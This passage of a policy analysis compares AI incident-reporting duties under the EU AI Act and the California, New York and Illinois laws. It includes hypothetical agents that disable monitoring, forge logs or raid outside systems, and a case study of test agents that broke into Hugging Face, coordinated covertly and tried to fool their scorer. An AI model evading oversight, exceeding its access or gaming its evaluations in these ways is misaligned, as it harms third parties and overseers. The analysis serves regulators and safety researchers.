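The Omnibus may have brought part of Article 73 forward. The original Act delayed the duties for AI in regulated products until August 2027, but the Omnibus replaced that clause with one that mentions only Chapter III. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that the duty to report serious incidents involving some of these products took effect on 2 August 2026.

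This is probably right about the start date, but the duty seems to cover hardly any systems yet, because the Omnibus postponed the part of Chapter III that defines "high-risk". A separate clause exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore release a recruitment system in November 2027, make no significant design changes and apparently never have to report an incident under Article 73. If public authorities are meant to use the system, the exemption ends in August 2030. A cautious provider might report anyway, since nobody has yet tested this reading in court.

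The guidance is also late. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not open a consultation on the draft until 26 September, and the consultation closed on 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The guidance was still a draft at the end of May 2026, and there is no public sign that the Commission has adopted a final version since.

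### An agent copies a hospital's data during a test

Suppose an American company has signed the Code and sells a model with systemic risk in the EU. In an internal test, an agent built on that model is supposed to attack a simulated network, but it reaches the real internet and copies 40,000 patient records from a hospital in Lyon.

The incident falls under Article 55, which places duties on the provider of the underlying model, and not under Article 73, because the test agent is not a high-risk system on the EU market. Copying the records probably breaches data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and the attack is also a serious cybersecurity breach. These two types of breach have different reporting deadlines, and the company should follow the shorter one, which is five days.

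| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 2 November 2026 | The agent copies the records |
| Wednesday 4 November | An engineer notices unusual traffic and suspects the agent |
| Friday 6 November | The company confirms that its model was involved |
| Wednesday 11 November | The first report is due, if the five days run from Friday |
| Wednesday 9 December | The first update is due, if the company filed on 11 November |
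| Friday 18 December | The company resolves the incident |
| Tuesday 16 February 2027 | The final report is due |

The AI Office might argue that the company became aware on Wednesday, when it had a reasonable suspicion, so a careful company would report by Monday 9 November. If nobody had noticed the traffic until January, the reporting period would have started then.

The deadline would be shorter if the agent had also destroyed patient records that the hospital could not restore. The Commission's draft lists such a loss as an example of irreversible disruption. The draft concerns only Article 73, but both articles use the same definition, so the company should probably report within two days.

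The company would tell the AI Office and, where applicable, a French authority. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires it to warn the hospital. Under the EU's general data protection law, once the hospital knows about the breach, it has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority and must tell patients if the breach puts them at high risk. The company could therefore meet its deadline under the Code while 40,000 patients remain uninformed because the hospital has neither noticed the break-in nor been told about it.

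### Unreleased models, near misses and loss of control

The answer would be less clear if the model had not yet been released. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The company could say that it was testing in a simulation, and a regulator could reply that the test stopped being a simulation when the agent entered a real hospital's network. The Act also excludes models that a developer creates solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but a company that intends to sell its model could hardly rely on that exclusion.

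A company might also use a model only for its own work, such as writing software. The Act's introductory text suggests that such use can fall outside the rules if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. An agent that copies patients' records would not meet the second condition.

The Code goes further than the Act here, because its signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, still recommends that reporting laws in the EU and US states cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would be better for the Act to cover these incidents expressly, since a company under pressure will be tempted to use any exception it can find. OpenAI notified the EU after its agents broke into Hugging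 Face during a test, rather than relying on such an exception.

Loss of control is one of four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But the definition of a serious incident does not include loss of control, which has no reporting deadline of its own. If an agent disables its monitoring software and ignores an order to stop, the company has no clear duty to report this unless it leads to one of the listed harms or a serious cybersecurity breach. The closest the Code comes to a deadline for loss of control is its deadline for such breaches, which covers a model copying its own weights to another computer.

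Near misses do not trigger a report under the Code either, though they can be a reason for a company to reassess its safety framework, the document in which it explains how it manages systemic risks. When a company reports a serious incident, it must include any connected patterns it has found, such as data on near misses. In the hospital example, the AI Office might therefore learn in December that agents had tried to leave the test environment 12 times before November. The information would have been much more useful after the first few attempts. GovAI recommends making near misses reportable.

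### When several systems cause the harm

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance for Article 73 assumes that one system causes an incident through one event. They point out that fuel prices in Germany rose when sellers' pricing algorithms reacted to each other, without explicit agreement. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off the value of shares within minutes. In such cases each system may work as its provider intended.

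The existing text can cover some of these cases. Suppose one company's agent manages a hospital's electricity use and another's controls the backup generator. During a power cut, each agent waits for the other to act, and a patient dies. The death would not have happened if either agent had acted correctly, so both errors meet the draft's test of causation and both providers would have to report. The definition also covers indirect causes, and the draft gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction.

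The test works less well when more systems are involved than the harm required. If three companies' agents each disconnect a power station, and losing any two stations is enough to black out a region, each provider can truthfully say that the blackout would have happened without its agent. A regulator could reply that the blackout would have been smaller or started later, and so would not have happened in the same form. But it would be simpler for the final guidance to state that a system counts as a cause if it contributed substantially to the harm. The OECD's definition already refers to a series of events and to one or more AI systems. The Commission quotes it in a footnote to the draft and says it wants to align its rules with the OECD's, so it could easily adopt this wording.

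One of the examples, higher fuel prices, doesn't obviously fit any of the four kinds of harm, so a better test of causation would not make it reportable. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers divided their work into small tasks that looked innocent. As they say, Article 73 would not clearly cover it. But the attackers used a general-purpose model, so Article 55 is the more relevant rule, and the Code expressly mentions cyberattacks.

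Another complaint is that the draft gives users, researchers and civil society groups no structured way to report incidents. This matters more when several systems are involved, because an outsider may be the only person who sees their combined effect. The Code does ask signatories to make it easier for third parties to report incidents, the AI Office runs a channel for whistleblowers, and Article 85 of the Act allows anyone to complain to a national authority about a suspected breach. But an Article 85 complaint must allege a breach, so it is poorly suited to harm caused by the interaction of systems that each complied with the law.

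### Who may see the reports

Under Article 73, a provider reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) in the country where it occurred. If the provider doesn't know the country, under the draft it reports to the authority where the deployer has its business. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If fundamental rights are at stake, it informs the bodies that protect them, such as an equality authority, which can ask it for documents. The Commission therefore receives reports from every member state and could connect failures that each national authority would see as unrelated.

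Under the Omnibus, some providers of high-risk systems report to the AI Office instead. These are companies that build the systems on their own general-purpose models, with some exceptions, and providers of systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Ireland and the system harms people in Poland, the AI Office must tell the Irish authority. The provision does not expressly require it to tell the Polish one, although the authorities have a general duty to cooperate.

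Reports about general-purpose models also go to the AI Office, but Article 55 does not specify when national authorities should receive them. The authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The AI Office publishes its penalty decisions about the AI systems it supervises and names the companies, but the Act does not create a public collection of incident reports.

Other developers have no right to see the reports either. GovAI criticises the EU for not requiring developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry, or to let an independent investigator examine a serious incident. After the Lyon incident, the AI Office might know how the agent left its test environment, while a rival preparing a similar test would know nothing about it. The AI Office could publish a general warning without naming the company, much as NASA does for aviation,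 but the Act does not require it to.

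## Incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's Article 55. A September 2026 explainer by the broadcaster CNA found no broad federal duty for AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour in their models before it causes concrete harm. Three states have passed laws that partly fill this gap. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three use the same words to define the incidents that companies must report, so any incident California's definition leaves out is also missing from the other two.

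### From the California Report to SB 53

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models. He then convened a group of experts, who published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group recommended transparency and incident reporting, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*, which describes SB 53 as a weaker sequel to SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025.

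The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) credits the group with "sound principles" in its opening findings and cites the group's report as evidence of potentially catastrophic risks. The law adopts the group's emphasis on transparency by requiring developers to publish certain documents and report certain incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to train or release a model.

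California's legislature wanted the authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" through incident reports. An analysis for the State Assembly describes the aim as tracking "severe or high-risk events". But the legislature's definition of an incident covers mostly severe events and few that are only high-risk.

### What California requires companies to report

The duty to report applies to every *frontier developer*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The company with the invoice agent is not a frontier developer, because it built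 its product on someone else's model. If its agent caused a reportable incident, the model's developer would have to report it.

A *critical safety incident* is any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
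4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

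These thresholds lead to odd results. If a developer loses control of an agent and the agent breaks one person's wrist, the developer must report it. If the agent instead destroys $900 million of property and injures nobody, the developer probably doesn't have to report it, unless the agent also deceived the developer. If a foreign spy agency stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report that either. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would have five days to report the theft.

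California's SB 53 does not cover every death that a frontier model causes. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose and the patient dies, the death counts under the law only if it involved a "loss of control". SB 53 does not define that phrase, but a model that makes a mistake while doing what its user asked would probably not qualify. The EU's definition is broader in this respect because it includes deaths that result from a malfunction.

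The fourth clause is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed. It is also the hardest to interpret, because SB 53 defines neither "deceptive techniques" nor "materially increased". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to the definition of an incident.

### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

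A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it might not apply when an AI agent nearly causes a fatal accident, even if the danger continues.

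A report under SB 53 must give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not have to include logs, a cause or a plan to prevent a repeat. The developer may amend the report when it learns more but does not have to, whereas the EU's Code requires regular updates and a final report.

Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

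Incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and rival companies can't obtain them through public records requests. Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also give the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed, though readers may still guess which developer was involved. Critics complain that these arrangements don't give the public full visibility (CalMatters, 2025).

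Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal use*, meaning use of a model by its own developer. These summaries are confidential too. They could reveal problems that no incident report would cover, but only problems the company has assessed.

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

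SB 53's maximum fine is low. The law does not prevent anyone from using a report as evidence, so reporting would still add $1.5 million in legal exposure for the hypothetical company in the earlier example. That is more than the maximum fine, so a company that considered only these two amounts would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught and fined in full. If the state discovered one in ten concealed incidents, the fine would have to exceed $15 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. Real companies also fear the publicity of a lawsuit by the attorney general, which may influence them more than the fine.

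### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She had wanted to follow California's 15-day reporting deadline, but legislators insisted on 72 hours, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor, J.B. Pritzker, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026.

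The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, require the same basic facts in a report and set a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
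| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Exempt from public records requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
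| First yearly summary | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Express power to pass those summaries to other governments | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

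When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. In California, a developer can argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until it has finished investigating. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whatever its own investigators have concluded.

New York's law is also the easiest to expand. Its new office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements to report what happens after an incident. It could probably use this power to demand logs or an analysis of causes. It might also try to require reports of near misses, but a company could object that the legislature chose to define incidents more narrowly. California and Illinois would probably need a new law to make similar changes.

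Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework start in 2028. The separate duty to report incidents starts in 2027, when the law takes effect.

The audits may not reveal unreported incidents, because they cover compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. However, a company's framework must explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor who found that the company had ignored this procedure would have to record it, and might discover an unreported incident.

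### An agent switches off its monitoring

Suppose engineers at a large frontier developer's offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago use an unreleased model as a programming agent. On Monday 1 February 2027, the agent switches off the software that monitors it, connects to a university's server without permission and uses the server to finish a task. Nobody is hurt, and the server is undamaged.

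The first three kinds of critical safety incident do not apply. Nobody has accessed the model's weights without permission, there has been no catastrophe, and the loss of control injured nobody. The company therefore has to report the event only if it meets every condition of the fourth clause:

- *Deceptive techniques against the developer.* If the agent switched off the monitoring because it was slowing down the task, and made no attempt to hide this, the company can argue that the agent disobeyed but did not deceive. If the agent also created false records to make the monitoring appear to be running, that looks much more like deception.
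- *Subverting controls or monitoring.* The agent did this in either case.
- *Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.* The agent was doing ordinary work, so this condition is met.
- *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* The company could point out that the agent only borrowed a poorly protected server. A regulator could answer that evading the developer's control is one of the three routes to catastrophe in the law itself, and that this agent has shown it can do so.

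*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the same clause and finds that the last condition appears the hardest to satisfy. If the agent created no false records, the company would probably not have to report the event in any of the three states. If the agent did create false records, it is uncertain whether the company would have to report the event.

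The table shows when the report would be due if the company's investigators found false records at 10 a.m. on Friday 5 February and its safety team decided on 15 February that the records showed a materially increased risk.

| State | Report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California | Saturday 20 February, although the company could argue for Tuesday 2 March | Cal OES |
| New York | 10 a.m. on Monday 8 February | The office in the Department of Financial Services |
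| Illinois | 10 a.m. on Monday 8 February | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |

The dates for New York and Illinois hold only if the false records were enough to support a reasonable belief that the risk had increased. The 24-hour deadline would not apply, because the agent posed no imminent risk to life.

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If the company had used the agent only in San Francisco, it would not have had to report the incident to New York. Illinois's law has no such clause, although a court might still expect some connection with the state.

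None of the three laws requires the company to tell the university, though other laws might require some disclosure. According to CNA, every state requires companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal data, and a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Neither rule would apply if the agent used only the server's computing power and the cost was trivial.

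The event could still appear in the company's next summary of internal-use risks. But Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to assess risks less thoroughly, or not at all, if a duty to report depends on the assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

The exemptions from public records laws cover reports of critical safety incidents. If a company voluntarily reports an event that turns out not to qualify as one, it may have to rely on other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, to keep the report confidential.

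### Narrow or broad thresholds

The first argument for narrow thresholds is that broad ones would take a lot of staff time. Suppose a developer's agents carry out two million tasks a day inside the company and break a rule in one of every 100,000. That is 20 violations a day, or 7,300 a year. If each report takes engineers and lawyers ten hours, the company needs about 40 full-time staff to write them. A state office that spends an hour on each report needs four staff for this company alone. Most of the reports would be trivial, so the office could easily miss a serious warning.

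Companies also have reason to fear incriminating themselves. In Illinois, a report goes directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue the company under the law. A duty to report every minor violation would give companies one more reason not to look for problems. Wei and Heim found that other industries mostly collect reports of near misses through voluntary systems, which supports this concern.

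Injury is also fairly easy to establish. A company usually knows whether someone has died, whereas identifying "dangerous behaviour" requires judgement. But the fourth clause already requires a lot of judgement, so the state laws don't have this advantage for the events that might provide an early warning.

Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies only have to report incidents that cause mass casualties, the government will mostly receive information it would have learned anyway. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. More generally, they want the duty to report to depend on whether an event would change how the government or the public understands the risks. A company might have to report unexpected model behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in biology or cyberattacks, or a failure of its safeguards.

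They also object that the fourth clause requires the company to reach a conclusion too early. Often nobody can tell whether an agent deceived its developer, or whether the danger has increased, without the investigation that a report is meant to prompt.

They point out that the state laws require very little information, so the laws could cover many more events without becoming a heavy burden. This is only partly convincing, because a company may spend days deciding whether it has to send even a short report and having lawyers check it. Their other suggestions would reduce the burden more. Companies could report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate, and start with a short notice for serious ones, as Wei and Heim also propose.

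A law can also set the threshold for reporting somewhere between actual harm and any broken rule. In the example above, suppose one violation in 500 involves an agent reaching a system outside the company. If the company had to report only those, it would file about 15 reports a year instead of 7,300, and they would include the agent that used the university's server. SAFE's draft takes a similar approach, with a test based on whether an agent entered someone else's system. This seems better than either extreme, because the company can check the facts quickly and the other system's owners have an obvious interest in knowing. It would miss dangerous behaviour that stays inside the company, so the clause on deception would still be useful, preferably without the requirement to show an increased catastrophic risk.

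Broader thresholds would achieve little if the office that received the reports did not share them. Arnold and Llerena criticise limits on sharing the internal-use summaries, which may contain the information most relevant to national security. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to share incident reports but do not mention these summaries. New York allows its office to share both.

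### Reports so far and pressure to change the law

There is no public sign that Cal OES has received a report of a critical safety incident. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told a legislative hearing that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. If there have been no reports, it could be because no critical safety incident has occurred, or because companies have interpreted the definition narrowly or ignored it. The first yearly summary may show whether Cal OES has received any reports, but it can't show how many incidents should have been reported.

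After the breach, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap in the law a mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had previously fought the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order can't change the definition of a critical safety incident, which is part of the statute.

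The federal government could also override the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to do so, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but Congress could override the state laws by passing its own, or the administration could challenge them in court. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An agency might therefore be able to keep some incidents secret through a contract.

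All three states also let officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own reporting rules. A developer can then comply with the state's rules by following the designated federal document. New York would still receive a copy of every report that the federal rules required, but California might not, so it could fail to learn of incidents at companies based there. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if that substitute also required independent audits.

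## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face told the public about the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI discovered four days later that the attackers were probably its own agents.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

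The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. OpenAI did not intend them to reach the internet or communicate with each other.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving each other messages in May, using an internal store of software packages. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an automated alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store in the same way, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the store crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it.

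OpenAI repaired the store and, on 6 July, reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. It resumed the tests the next day. JFrog got a prompt warning because software companies have an established practice for reporting flaws to each other. OpenAI had no similar routine for reporting the agents' behaviour, even internally. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as several missed chances to act.

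### Who knew what, and when

| Date | What happened | What prompted it | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected them and cut them off | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | Hugging Face, then law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published an account of the attack | Its own investigation | The public, including OpenAI |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its data | Hugging Face's account | Hugging Face, which heard from OpenAI only as a customer |
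| 19 July | OpenAI found agents misusing its own systems and began stopping the tests | An automated alert | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack | OpenAI's request that Hugging Face replace stolen credentials | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI published its role | The discovery on 20 July | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI disclosed that agents had also used accounts on four other services | Its continuing review | The public; OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners |
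| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their reports | The investigations | The public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know which model powered it. It suggested that the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open model without restrictions. It did not raise the possibility that a leading developer had lost control of a test. The company promised to contact any affected customers and advised all users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords.

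During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards unexpectedly blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It used an open model on its own computers instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme that gives defenders less restricted access, though this access would have helped more a week earlier.

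The companies made the connection almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI system had appeared in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this exchange from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

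Each company therefore had evidence that pointed to the other. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the name or whether the company recognised it as OpenAI's. But if the companies had compared their evidence on 13 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests six days earlier, before agents used material left over from the attack to regain control of OpenAI's systems.

Outsiders knew even less. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a 20 July entry in the organisation's incident monitor, recorded the attack without mentioning OpenAI. The entry was accurate, but anyone searching the monitor for incidents involving OpenAI's models would have missed it.

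Hugging Face, the victim, also published the more useful technical account, a detailed timeline released on 29 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an extract describing about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Hugging Face included code and evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI's 37-page report is almost all text. OpenAI's report is more useful for understanding why the company missed the warnings.

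### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents behaved. METR tests what AI models can do and how they might cause harm, and Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

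METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. OpenAI paid no fee but provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. The researchers had to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

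The researchers received over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI had first provided only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack, and supplied a much broader set after the researchers pointed out that the material was incomplete. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. Outsiders had far less information about EchoLeak, the Microsoft Copilot flaw. METR calls the arrangement an excellent precedent.

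But the researchers agreed not to examine the most important questions about OpenAI's conduct: its safeguards, its investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat and the extent of the security breach. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the events in May and the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The researchers could not run the main model involved, search OpenAI's systems themselves or read OpenAI's report before publication.

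These limits affect how much trust to put in OpenAI's account. For example, OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but METR and Redwood did not check this claim. Nathan Calvin of the policy organisation Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator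 with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were studying. METR did not catch any of them lying but could not rule it out.

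### What the agents were trying to do

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They also found that agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

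OpenAI and the outside researchers explained the attack differently. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that, within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. In their account, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately. OpenAI had not switched on such a check.

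The researchers' explanation seems better supported, since it draws on the agents' own reasoning and messages. OpenAI's August report still says that agents thought Hugging Face might host solutions, among other useful material. Both explanations may be partly right, as agents had searched for test material before the attack began, but METR found that this was not the main reason for it.

This difference matters because an agent that tries to fool the scorer, rather than just stealing answers, is deceiving its developer as well as cheating. The agents worked hard to find ways to falsify or delete records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries, but the researchers found only small experiments and no case in which an agent erased evidence of an attack.

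OpenAI's first explanation had already spread widely by then. Its statement now links to the August findings at the top, but the original text remains below. In September, *Mission Local* still described the attack as essentially an effort to steal the test's answers. An early notice is valuable even if parts of it turn out to be wrong, but its readers may never see the correction.

### Why California did not require a report

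Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force at the time, and an official at Cal OES said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither is quoted explaining which condition the breach failed to meet.

Three of the four clauses require death, injury or a catastrophe, so only the one on a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring could apply. Arnold and Llerena of LawAI, a legal research organisation, applied this clause to the breach in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it.

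They thought the breach arguably met the condition that the behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, because ExploitGym was designed to make models attack software in a controlled environment, not a real company. They were less sure about deception, because there was no public information on whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

METR and Redwood's findings fill much of that gap, and the condition on deception was probably met. OpenAI could reply that the agents wanted to fool a scorer rather than its security staff, that the check they feared did not exist and that their falsification was small in scale. But the scorer was part of how OpenAI evaluated its models, and developers rely on records of agents' actions to monitor them. The clause also covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls, which suggests that an attempt may be enough. The agents'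 deception of Hugging Face would not count, because the clause only covers deception of the developer.

The final condition, that the incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, is harder to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that the breach injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and together achieved things they could not have achieved alone. The state's conclusion is defensible, but a court could reasonably decide either way.

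The timing supports Arnold and Llerena's complaint that the clause requires a conclusion too early. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, a report was due on 4 August, but the best public evidence of deception did not appear until 26 August.

A report to California would also have contained less than OpenAI had voluntarily published on 21 July, and the public could not have read it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since opened an investigation, which may be able to examine the decisions that METR and Redwood could not. Members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI but have had little success, according to *Mission Local*. Scott Wiener told the newspaper that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach.

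### Why OpenAI told the European Union

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public, according to The Financial Express. Hugging Face had published its account on 16 July, so the officials presumably meant before OpenAI disclosed its own involvement. In that case, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of finding the connection. The officials added that the company would also report the incident, which suggests the early notice was informal.

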